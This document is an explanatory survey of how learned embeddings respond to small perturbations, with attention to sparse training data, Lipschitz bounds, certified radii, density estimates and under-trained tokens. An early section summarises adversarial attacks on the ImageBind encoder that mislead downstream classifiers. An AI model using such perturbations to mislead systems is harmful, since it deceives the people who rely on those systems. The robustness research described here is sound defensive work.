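# Sensitivity of learned embeddings to small perturbations where training data is sparse

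## Embeddings, small perturbations and how sensitivity is measured

An embedding is the vector that a trained model assigns to an input, such as an image, a sound, a sentence, or a token (one of the words or word fragments into which a language model splits its text). The part of the model that computes this vector is called the encoder. Search engines, classifiers and language models then work from the vector instead of the raw input, and they rely on similar inputs having similar vectors. This is usually the case, but a change too slight for a person to notice can move an embedding a long way, and in some systems a very small change in the embedding is enough to change the result. Researchers have long suspected that this happens mostly where the encoder had few training examples to learn from, but that is hard to test without a precise measure of sensitivity.

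Encoders such as ImageBind place images, sounds and text in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog normally lands near the sound of barking. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked such encoders by slightly altering a recording of a barking dog. The recording still sounded close to the original, but its embedding moved toward that of a text they had chosen, and programs that used the embedding treated the barking as a classical concert.

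The same team measured the effect on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They paired each photograph with a random label and measured the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). The average was 0.09, compared with 0.29 for photographs and their true labels. They then changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The average similarity to the random label rose to 0.57, about twice the average for true labels, and the random label became ImageBind's nearest label for 93% of the photographs. The attack used full access to the encoder's internals and 7,500 rounds of optimisation, so the result shows what small perturbations can do but not how often they have this effect.

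### The encoder and the later step

We can write such a system as two functions. The encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into an embedding $e = g(x)$, and a later step $h$ turns $e$ into a result. In a classifier, $h$ gives each class a score and picks the highest. In a search system, $h$ compares $e$ with the stored embeddings of documents and returns the closest. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model in the same way. There, $g$ is everything up to the last hidden vector, and $h$ includes the final matrix, which turns that vector into one score per vocabulary token.

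How far $g$ moves the embedding when the input changes is a separate question from how much the output of $h$ changes when the embedding moves, whatever moved it.

Calling an embedding fragile is incomplete without specifying the later step $h$, because a displacement that makes one step fail can be nearly harmless to another. In another of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues could query ImageBind but had no access to its gradients. They stopped the attack once an image's similarity to the target text reached about 0.26, roughly the level of a correct pair. This misled a classifier built on the embedding 98% of the time, but an image generator using the same embeddings almost never produced the target. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target 38% of the time.

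### Where perturbations come from

A perturbation is a small change to an input, to an embedding or to a network's internal activations. An adversarial perturbation is one that a person or an optimisation procedure has searched for because it does damage. Random noise comes from a source that has no information about the model, such as a camera sensor. Rounding error arises at every layer of the computation because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits.

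Adversarial perturbations matter even without an adversary because they are the worst case. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) keep the word "attack" for convenience in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, but note that the mathematics doesn't require intent. A guarantee that holds for every input change below some size also covers random noise below that size. It doesn't automatically cover rounding error, since much of that doesn't pass through the input.

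### Norms, the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

"Small" needs a norm, a rule for the size of a vector. Two are in common use. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single entry in absolute value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting each one by 1/255 gives a perturbation of about 0.004 in $\ell_\infty$ but about 1.5 in $\ell_2$. An encoder can therefore look very unstable in one norm and unremarkable in the other, and sensitivity figures from two papers are hard to compare unless both use the same norm. From here on, length means $\ell_2$ unless stated otherwise.

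The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of first derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. A very small change $\delta$ in the input moves the output by approximately $J(x)\delta$, so the distance moved depends on the direction of $\delta$. Along a unit vector $v$, the output moves at a rate of $\|J(x)v\|_2$ per unit of input distance, which Islam and colleagues call the absolute directional condition number. One can estimate it by taking a short step of length $\epsilon$ along $v$ and dividing the size of the change in the output by $\epsilon$, provided $\epsilon$ isn't so small that rounding error dominates the difference.

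At a single input, a model can be very sensitive to perturbations in some directions and almost insensitive in others. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the same team computed the Jacobian of the language model Llama-3.1-8B from its input embedding to its last hidden vector. The condition number was 615 in the most sensitive direction, 31 in the fiftieth of the 4,096 principal directions, and about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ in the last. The largest of these values, the spectral norm of the Jacobian, is the usual worst-case measure, but Islam and colleagues consider it too pessimistic a summary for models with this many dimensions.

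The Jacobian describes a single point, while a perturbation has some length and may reach places where the derivatives differ. The local Lipschitz constant $L$ deals with this. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a stated neighbourhood, so that for any two points $u$ and $v$ in the neighbourhood

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2 \le L\,\|u - v\|_2.$$

For a differentiable function with a single output, $L$ equals the largest gradient length anywhere in the neighbourhood, provided the neighbourhood is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A global Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality over the whole input space and can be far larger, because one steep spot anywhere is enough to raise it. The local constant is therefore the relevant one for questions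 about particular regions, such as those with little training data.

### The safe radius

Sensitivity becomes a changed result only when it overcomes a margin. The margin $m$ is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. Let $s(e)$ be that gap as a function of the embedding, so that $s(e) = m$ at the starting point, and suppose $s$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ nearby. Move the embedding by $\delta$. The gap can shrink by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves

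$$s(e + \delta) \ge m - L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\|\delta\|_2 < m/L$, so a shift shorter than $m/L$ cannot move the runner-up ahead of the winner. With $m = 0.2$ and $L = 4$, the safe radius is $0.2/4 = 0.05$. A shift of length 0.04 lowers the gap by at most 0.16, so the winner still leads by at least 0.04. A shift of length 0.06 could lower the gap by 0.24 and reverse the result, but it may not, because $L$ describes the worst direction and most shifts point in other directions.

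With more than two candidates, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses a separate gap and constant for each rival. The safe radius is then the smallest of the ratios $m_j/L_j$. The runner-up doesn't always have the smallest ratio, because the gap to a third-place class may be able to close faster. Brau and colleagues use a single constant for the whole list of scores. One score can fall while the other rises, so the gap can change by up to $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the list does, and the radius becomes $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$. If the 4 in the example were a constant of that kind, the guarantee would shrink from 0.05 to about 0.035. If $L$ holds only within some distance $r$ of the starting point, the guarantee can't extend beyond $r$, even if $m/L$ is larger.

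The guarantee is especially simple for search. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, considers a system that returns a document when the inner product of its embedding and the query's exceeds a threshold. If document embeddings are scaled to length 1, moving the query's embedding changes the inner product by no more than the distance moved, so $L = 1$ and the margin equals the safe radius. In Koomullil's example, substituting a synonym moves the query's embedding by 0.35, which is more than the margin of 0.10, so the result is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, though it may.

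The radius so far applies to $h$, so it is measured around the embedding. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) converts a safe radius $R$ around the embedding into one around the input by dividing it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which gives $R/L_g$. If the encoder $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor of 5, the radius of 0.05 in the example becomes 0.01.

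The division is safe but often too cautious. The constant for a sequence of functions is bounded by multiplying their individual constants, and this bound is exact only if the direction that one step stretches most is also the direction that the next step stretches most. Suppose $g$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and $h$ does the reverse. Each has Lipschitz constant 10, so the product is 100, but applying both leaves every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The slack accumulates across the dozens of layers of a deep network, and Brau and colleagues describe the layer-by-layer product as overly pessimistic. Some of the slack has come from mistakes. Luo and colleagues found papers that gave the constant of the sigmoid, a common component, as 1 when it is 1/4.

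Estimating $L$ from sampled pairs of points has the opposite fault. The largest ratio found may be smaller than the true maximum, in which case $m/L$ is too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) computes radii from an estimated local constant and therefore presents them as approximations. A certified radius, which is a perturbation size below which the result is proven to stay the same, requires an upper bound on $L$.

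Training data is not a term in $m/L$, so a shortage of it can make a system fragile only by making the encoder or a later step steeper, or by shrinking the margin. The kind of shortage also matters, because a point can have few data points around it (low data density) even where training constrained the encoder well (good training coverage).

### Random directions miss

A random direction almost never comes close to the worst direction, which is one, or one of a handful, among thousands. If $v$ is a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, its squared coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so the typical size of any one coordinate is $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same holds for the component of $v$ along any fixed direction, because $v$ is equally likely to point in every direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.01 along a given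 direction.

If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $r$ from an input, an adversarial perturbation of length $r$ can reach it, but a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries, up to constant factors, and extended it to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, where tolerance to random noise was at least 15 times the tolerance to adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* also considers an adversary confined to a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$, so an adversary with just 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10.

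Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of adversarial and random perturbations on real image classifiers in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each image, they used gradients to find an adversarial perturbation that changed the predicted class. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long and recorded whether any changed the class.

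| Images | Values per image ($d$) | $\sqrt{d}$ | Images open to an adversarial change | Of those, images that any of 2,000 random changes flipped, at up to 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 28 | 53% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 52 | 77% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 90% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 388 | 94% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 388 | 97% | 1.4% |

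Nearly every ImageNet image had an adversarial perturbation, but noise ten times as long almost never changed the classification in 2,000 attempts. The results for the smaller images are less clear-cut. An image counts as flipped if even one of 2,000 attempts succeeds, so the great majority of individual attempts could fail even where the figure is 41%, but noise is still far from harmless there. The CIFAR-10 figure was 2.6% at five times the adversarial length and 0.2% at twice the length. Dimension isn't the only thing that varies down the table, because the ImageNet models chose among 1,000 classes and the others mostly chose between two at a time.

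The CIFAR-10 figure is in fact much higher than flat-boundary theory allows. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$, and noise spread evenly over a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input, the chance of crossing is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With $\delta = 10\epsilon$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the chance is about one in ten million per attempt. Two thousand attempts per image should then flip about one image in 5,000, but they flipped two in five. Either the real boundaries bend appreciably over such distances, or the adversarial search overestimated $\epsilon$. The second is quite plausible, because the search followed one gradient direction per image and the nearest boundary crossing may lie in a different direction. By the same arithmetic, if the true distance were about 40% shorter, one success in 2,000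 attempts would be likely.

Passing a random-noise test is weak evidence of robustness in the worst direction, and drawing more samples barely helps in high dimensions. Random noise is informative mainly where margins are close to zero. Sutton and colleagues construct such a case, in which typical points get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows and the probability that random noise flips the class does not shrink toward zero.

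### Why low sensitivity alone is no virtue

An encoder that maps every input to the same vector has a Jacobian of zero everywhere and a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it is useless. A smaller constant is not an improvement in itself. Dividing every embedding by 100 reduces the encoder's constant a hundredfold, but it also shrinks the distances between embeddings by the same factor, and so reduces the safe radius that a given later step can provide. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* makes the same point about scaling up, which raises the constant without increasing the radius at the input. Stability also does not imply correctness. As Brau and colleagues note, a model that is confidently wrong at some input can have a valid certificate, which guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

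A useful encoder has to stay put under changes that don't matter and move under changes that do. Koomullil turns this into a definition he calls selective sensitivity. For a text $x$, list some edits that preserve its meaning (synonyms, word order, punctuation) and some that alter it (a negation, a different name, a different quantity). Let $R_{\text{inv}}$ be the farthest that any meaning-preserving edit moves the embedding, and $R_{\text{sig}}$ the shortest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. The encoder is selectively sensitive at $x$ if

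$$\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2 > 0,$$

that is, if every edit that changes the meaning moves the embedding farther than every edit that doesn't. The constant encoder fails, because both distances are zero.

Koomullil tested two encoders on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and a panel of three other models checked them. Every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding farther than every paraphrase for 30% of the questions with the commercial encoder text-embedding-3-large and for 20% with an open one, all-mpnet-base-v2. Koomullil's explanation for these low percentages is that encoders represent short texts largely by their surface form, so inserting "not" moves the embedding less than rewording the sentence does. On 64 longer paragraphs from the same benchmark,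 every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding farther than every paraphrase for all 64 with the first encoder and for 63 with the second.

The 30% figure depends heavily on the lists of edits. The test compares the worst of 25 paraphrases with the mildest of 15 alterations, so adding edits to either list can only narrow the gap. In an exploratory breakdown for the commercial encoder, comparing trivial changes of spacing, case and punctuation with a swapped name gave a positive gap for 97% of the short questions. Comparing full paraphrase with a single altered attribute, such as a date, gave one for 45%. Search results can change even when the gap is positive. The commercial encoder passed every time on the long paragraphs, but a paraphrase changed the set of ten documents returned in 63% of cases.

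## What it means for a region to be sparsely populated

A sparse region can be one where few data points lie, where training did little to shape the model, or where real data never falls. These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others.

Data density is the number of data points per unit volume around a given point. It depends on which points are counted, such as the training inputs, their embeddings, or the vectors stored in a search index. An input can have few training inputs near it even when its embedding has many other embeddings nearby.

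Training coverage is how much the training examples have shaped the model's behaviour at a given point. Suppose we fit a straight line to two data points, at $x = 0$ and $x = 10$. The two points fix the line's value at $x = 5$, so coverage there is good even though the data density is zero. If we instead fit a ninth-degree polynomial, infinitely many curves pass through both points, and the value at $x = 5$ could be anything. Coverage therefore depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the data, so we can't determine it just by counting neighbouring examples.

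The data manifold is a surface, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, near which we assume real data lies. Photographs are an example, because almost no choice of pixel values looks like one. If $M$ is the surface, the distance of a point $x$ from it is

$$\text{dist}(x, M) = \min_{p \in M} \|x - p\|_2.$$

A photograph of a rarely photographed animal can lie on a part of the surface with few examples, while adding a little static to a photograph of a common animal moves it just off a part with many.

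### Density from neighbour distances

The usual way to estimate density is to grow a ball around a point until it contains $k$ data points. If the density $f$ is roughly constant inside the ball, a ball of volume $V$ should hold a fraction $fV$ of all $n$ points. Setting that fraction equal to $k/n$ gives

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{nV}, \qquad V = c_d\, r_k^{\,d},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d$ is the dimension and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, apply this estimate to the embeddings of image and text classifiers to find inputs that the classifier probably gets wrong. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution, and the ball shrinks by itself where data is plentiful.

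The exponent $d$ makes the density estimate very sensitive to neighbour distance in high dimensions. If one point's neighbour distance is 10% larger than another's, its estimated density is lower by a factor of $1.1^d$, which is about 6.7 in 20 dimensions and about $6 \times 10^{31}$ in 768 dimensions, the size of the vectors in the language model BERT-base. In 768 dimensions, even a 1% error in the distance changes the estimate by a factor of about 2,000.

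More data barely reduces sparsity if the points fill all the dimensions of the space. Collecting ten times as many points shortens the typical distance between neighbours by 11% in 20 dimensions and by 0.3% in 768.

Taking logarithms makes the numbers manageable, as Li, Chen and colleagues do before they combine density with other scores:

$$\log \hat f(x) = \log\frac{k}{n c_d} - d \log r_k.$$

For fixed $k$, $n$ and $d$, only $r_k$ varies from point to point. Ranking points from highest to lowest density therefore ranks them from smallest to largest neighbour distance, so for many purposes one can compare distances without computing the density.

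The choice of $k$ needs care when classes differ in size. With $k = 50$, the ball must contain half of a class of 100 examples but only 0.5% of a class of 10,000. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* therefore sets $k$ to a fixed fraction $\eta$ of each class. The estimate becomes $\eta/(c_d r^d)$, which no longer includes class size.

### Intrinsic dimension

Embeddings seldom vary in every direction available to them. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data varies near a point. For points on a surface, it is the appropriate exponent for converting neighbour distance to density. If the intrinsic dimension is 10, a neighbour distance 10% larger means the density is lower by a factor of 2.6, however many components the vectors have.

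The two-nearest-neighbour estimator recovers this number from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the density is constant out to $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$, and the chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes:

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1.$$

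The median of the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten. One standard estimate of $d$ is 1 divided by the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$ over many points, so an average of 0.1 gives an estimate of ten dimensions. The constant $c_d$ and the density cancel in the ratio. The assumption of constant density is most doubtful in sparse regions, because the second neighbour is farther away there and the density can change more over that distance.

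*Less is More* (2025) applies the estimator locally, to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 token vectors from the last layer of the language model RoBERTa. The estimated dimension varies widely from token to token, which is another argument against comparing densities. Density in eight dimensions is measured in points per unit of length to the eighth power, and in twelve dimensions per unit to the twelfth, so the two can't be meaningfully compared, whereas neighbour distances have the same unit everywhere.

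In the same experiments, training changed the geometry around points that it never used. After the team trained RoBERTa further on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues, the local dimension on other dialogues from that collection fell by an average of 1.19 standard deviations. The corresponding differences on Reddit comments and Wikipedia text were only 0.08 and 0.10. Coverage evidently spread from the training dialogues to similar ones, although a drop in dimension is at best an indirect sign of this.

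### Rare words in BERT

BERT has one vector for each item in its vocabulary, which it looks up before taking any context into account. These vectors are a convenient test case because a word's frequency is a rough guide to how much training its vector received. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that rarer words' vectors were farther from their nearest neighbours. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, repeated the measurement but ranked words by their frequency in a question-answering dataset instead of Wikipedia. The last column shows the average distance divided by the average length of the vectors.

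| Frequency rank | Distance to 5th neighbour (Lee and colleagues) | Distance to 5th neighbour (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | Vector length (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | Distance ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100–500 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 500–5,000 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 0.92 |

The two sets of distances differ in level but agree in direction. Converting them to densities in 768 dimensions would give absurd results, since the 36% increase in Lee and colleagues' figures corresponds to a density ratio of about $10^{101}$. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, the ratio would be about 21.

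Most of the increase in distance comes from longer vectors. In the Wikipedia-ranked figures, distances grow by 61% from the most common words to the rarest group, while vector length grows by 53%. Distance relative to length rises by only 6% overall and peaks in the third group. Whether length should count depends on how the vectors are used later. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the inner product grows with it. The average inner product with near neighbours more than doubles across the table, from 0.73 to 1.61, so by that measure rare words are closer to their neighbours than common words are.

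Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that "holes" where meaning is poorly defined could form around rare words. They add that a BERT sentence embedding may land in such a hole because it averages word vectors in context. They infer poor coverage from low density, without directly testing what the model does in the gaps. They did find that reshaping the sentence embeddings into a Gaussian cloud, which has no holes, improved agreement with human similarity ratings by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. But the reshaping also spreads the embeddings more evenly over directions, which alone could account for some or all of the gain.

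The pattern doesn't hold in every embedding space either. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) examined contextual embeddings, which a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. In multilingual BERT, rare words lay near the origin and frequent words far from it, the reverse of English BERT. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that, relative to human judgement, cosine similarity between BERT's contextual embeddings understates how similar frequent words are, even for two uses of the same word. A search for sparse regions in that space using cosine neighbours could therefore flag words that BERT had seen very often.

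### Under-trained tokens

An under-trained token is a vocabulary item that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary from a different collection of text than the one they train on. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Language models often fail to repeat such tokens. Almost no training data covers their vectors, so if poor coverage meant low density, these vectors would be isolated.

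In January 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured how far each of the 50,257 tokens lay from their average, the centroid. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, the average distance was 1.00, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" and several similar tokens lay only about 0.06 away. Two points within 0.063 of the centroid are at most 0.126 apart, so these tokens are tightly packed. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports clustering in the chat version of Llama 2, but part of its evidence is a two-dimensional map, which doesn't preserve distances faithfully.

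The anomalous tokens' distance from the centroid varies by model. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they were again the closest tokens to the centroid, at about 1.53 against an average of 3.39. In GPT2-xl, the largest, they were among the farthest, at about 3.33 against an average of 1.84, and the closest tokens were very common ones such as " It" and " That". A rule that treated a large distance from the centroid as a sign of poor training would give the reverse of the correct result for GPT-J, where the anomalous tokens are close to the centroid.

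*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) attributes the crowding to how token vectors are trained. A language model uses one table of vectors to read tokens and another to score candidates for the next token, though some models use a single table for both.

If the input embedding table is separate from the output table, a token that never occurs in training receives no gradient. Its vector stays at its initial value, which is usually small, or shrinks toward zero if training applies weight decay, a slight reduction of the weights at every step. The vectors of such tokens end up near the origin and therefore close to each other.

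In the output table, every training step adjusts every token's vector. Tokens that are never the right answer are all pushed away from the model's average output in much the same way, so they end up sharing a direction. In both tables, the tokens are crowded together because training did little to separate them.

GPT-J has separate tables for input and output embeddings, so its cluster fits the first explanation well. The GPT-2 models use one table for both, which explains a shared direction but not why the cluster is near the centroid in one model and far from it in another. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started from different initial values.

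Rare words are spread out in BERT, whereas under-trained tokens cluster together. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) cites several earlier papers in which low-frequency tokens cluster because they have hardly moved from their starting points. Both observations could be correct. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 items and the table above stops at rank 10,000, so even its rarest group received a lot of training. Perhaps a vector starts close to other untrained vectors, moves away as training begins to distinguish it, and ends up in a denser neighbourhood only if its word is very common. If so, a vector could have close neighbours after either a great deal of training or almost none.

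Sparsity can be measured more directly for tokens, by counting how often each occurs in the training text. Land and Bartolo did this for OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The length of a token's input vector correlated strongly with its count, and so did the distance of its output vector from those of tokens known to be unused. The relationship held across about ten orders of magnitude, not just for the rarest tokens. Image encoders have no comparable count, because they have no separate table entry for each photograph and every training image adjusts weights that all the others use.

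### Feature collapse

Under-trained tokens cluster together in embedding space, but unfamiliar inputs can also land among familiar ones. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes feature collapse, in which a model maps distinct examples to the same representation, so no downstream component can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

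Suppose an encoder takes two numbers and discards the second, so $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and every training input has $x_2$ close to 0. The input $(1, 50)$ is far from all the training data, but it has the same embedding, 1, as the ordinary input $(1, 0)$. The density of training inputs near $(1, 50)$ is therefore practically zero, even though the density of training embeddings near 1 is as high as anywhere. Training a classifier can favor such an encoder whenever $x_2$ doesn't help separate the training classes.

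An upper limit on the encoder's Lipschitz constant can't prevent this, since it only stops the encoder from pushing inputs too far apart. Preventing collapse takes a lower limit as well:

$$\ell\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad \ell > 0.$$

In the example $\ell$ would have to be zero, because $(1, 50)$ and $(1, 0)$ are 50 apart and their embeddings coincide.

According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), a model's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data only if its output layer responds to distances in the representation space and its encoder makes those distances correspond meaningfully to distances on the data manifold. Ordinary training guarantees neither, although some encoders have constraints designed to preserve distance. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation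 on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) still treated feature collapse as an open problem and argued that the usual Lipschitz constraints hindered practical use.

Because of collapse, an encoder can also be insensitive to some perturbations where data is sparse. The output of the encoder above doesn't depend on $x_2$, so changing $x_2$ at $(1, 50)$ leaves the embedding unchanged.

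### Anisotropy and global thresholds

A simple way to flag sparse regions is to apply one distance cutoff to the whole space, for example by calling an embedding isolated if its fifth-nearest neighbour is farther away than the cutoff. This works only if distances are roughly comparable across the space. Often they aren't, and one reason is anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) summarises the evidence that even randomly chosen words have contextual embeddings with high cosine similarity, whereas evenly spread directions would give an average near zero.

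Part of this comes from a component that all the vectors share. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a common vector of length $a$ and an individual part of length $b$, with the individual parts at right angles to the common vector and to each other. The cosine similarity of any two embeddings is then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

If the length $a$ of the common vector is twice the length $b$ of the individual parts, two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.8. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore count even unrelated words as close neighbours of every word in the vocabulary. The common vector doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels in the subtraction and leaves a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

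Euclidean distance is also difficult to use, because the spread differs from one region to another. In the Wikipedia-ranked BERT figures, a cutoff of 1.1 for the distance to the fifth neighbour would fall between the averages for the second and third groups. It would pass the typical word in the top 500 and flag the typical word below that, so it would mostly sort words by frequency. It could flag a rare word whose neighbours are unusually close for its rank and pass a common word that is unusually isolated for its rank.

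Word frequency accounts for much of the anisotropy. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identified a direction in the output table along which vectors are ordered by word frequency, and removing it made the remaining directions more even. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that words of similar frequency form local regions, and that correcting these regions separately works better than applying one correction to the whole space. On one set of sentences, BERT's evenness score was 0.00003 before any correction, 0.48 after a global correction, and 0.68 after correcting each cluster separately. It is likewise safer to set density cutoffs by comparing a point's neighbour distance with those of other points in its own cluster, class or frequency band.

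### Matching the measure to the question

Whether a small shift changes the result of a nearest-neighbour search depends on the density of the stored embeddings. A query that coincides with one stored vector has to move at least half the distance to the nearest other vector before the result changes. Low density therefore makes the result more stable. The packed tokens in GPT-J are at most 0.126 apart, so a shift of about 0.063 in the right direction is enough to bring one closer to another token's vector than to its original position. The density of stored embeddings also affects hubs, which are vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others.

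How likely the encoder is to be steep or erratic at an input depends on training coverage there. Neighbour distances among training inputs are the usual proxy for coverage, and they're reasonable if the encoder treats nearby inputs alike. Neighbour distances among embeddings are a weaker proxy, because they come from the encoder being assessed, and feature collapse can make a sparse region look dense. Counts of training examples are better where available, as they are for tokens and labelled classes.

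Distance from the manifold matters when a perturbation may have produced an input that is no longer plausible. It is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because we know the manifold only through the data points near it. If a point has many neighbours, we can use them to estimate the manifold's local directions and check whether the perturbation follows those directions. Without enough neighbours for that estimate, we cannot distinguish a point off the manifold from one on a part of it that has little data.

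## Why an encoder is unconstrained where training data is thin

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. Inputs outside the training set do not enter into that number. This suggests an argument for why a model may be fragile where training data is thin:

1. The loss constrains the model only at the training points and some way around them.
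2. Many different functions fit those points equally well.
3. Training need not select one that is flat elsewhere.
4. The model's behaviour elsewhere therefore depends on its initial weights and its architecture, and it can be steep.

The argument is about training coverage, and low data density matters only because it is a likely cause of poor coverage. The argument holds fully in a linear model, but in larger models there is an objection to each step, and some of these objections are good.

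### A linear example

Take a model that multiplies each of 10,001 input values by a weight, adds up the results to get $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and predicts a class from the sign. Every training input is zero except in its first coordinate, which is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that depends on $y f(x)$, the gradient for weight $w_j$ is

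$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \mathcal{L}'(y f(x))\, y\, x_j.$$

This is zero for every weight except the first, because $x_j = 0$. Suppose training stops when the first weight is 1. The other 10,000 weights still have their initial values, which are random with standard deviation 0.1, so they form a vector of length about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1 = 10$.

At the training point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the output is 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 opposite to the untrained weights changes the output by $-0.1 \times 10 = -1$, which brings it to 0, the boundary between the classes. The boundary is ten times as far away along the first axis. A random perturbation of length 0.1 has a component of about 0.001 along the untrained weights, so it shifts the output by about 0.01.

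A million examples at $+1$ would make the data very dense there, but the other weights would still get no gradient. Training has fixed the output at this point but left the slope free in 10,000 of the 10,001 directions, so data can cover one direction well without covering the others.

Training for longer raises the first weight and therefore the margin, but only slowly, because under the logistic loss (the usual loss for two classes) the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. At an output of 10, the gradient is about 11,000 times smaller than at an output of 0, and a perturbation of length 1 can still reach the boundary.

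Random noise matters more for an encoder than for a model with a single output. If the model has 768 outputs, each with its own 10,000 untrained weights, the worst perturbation of length 0.1 moves the embedding by about 1.3. A random one moves it by about 0.28, because the small shifts in the 768 coordinates add up. The worst perturbation therefore has less than 5 times the effect of a random one, compared with 100 times for a single output. The random shift points in no particular direction, though, so it is still unlikely to move the embedding toward any given target.

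### The theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

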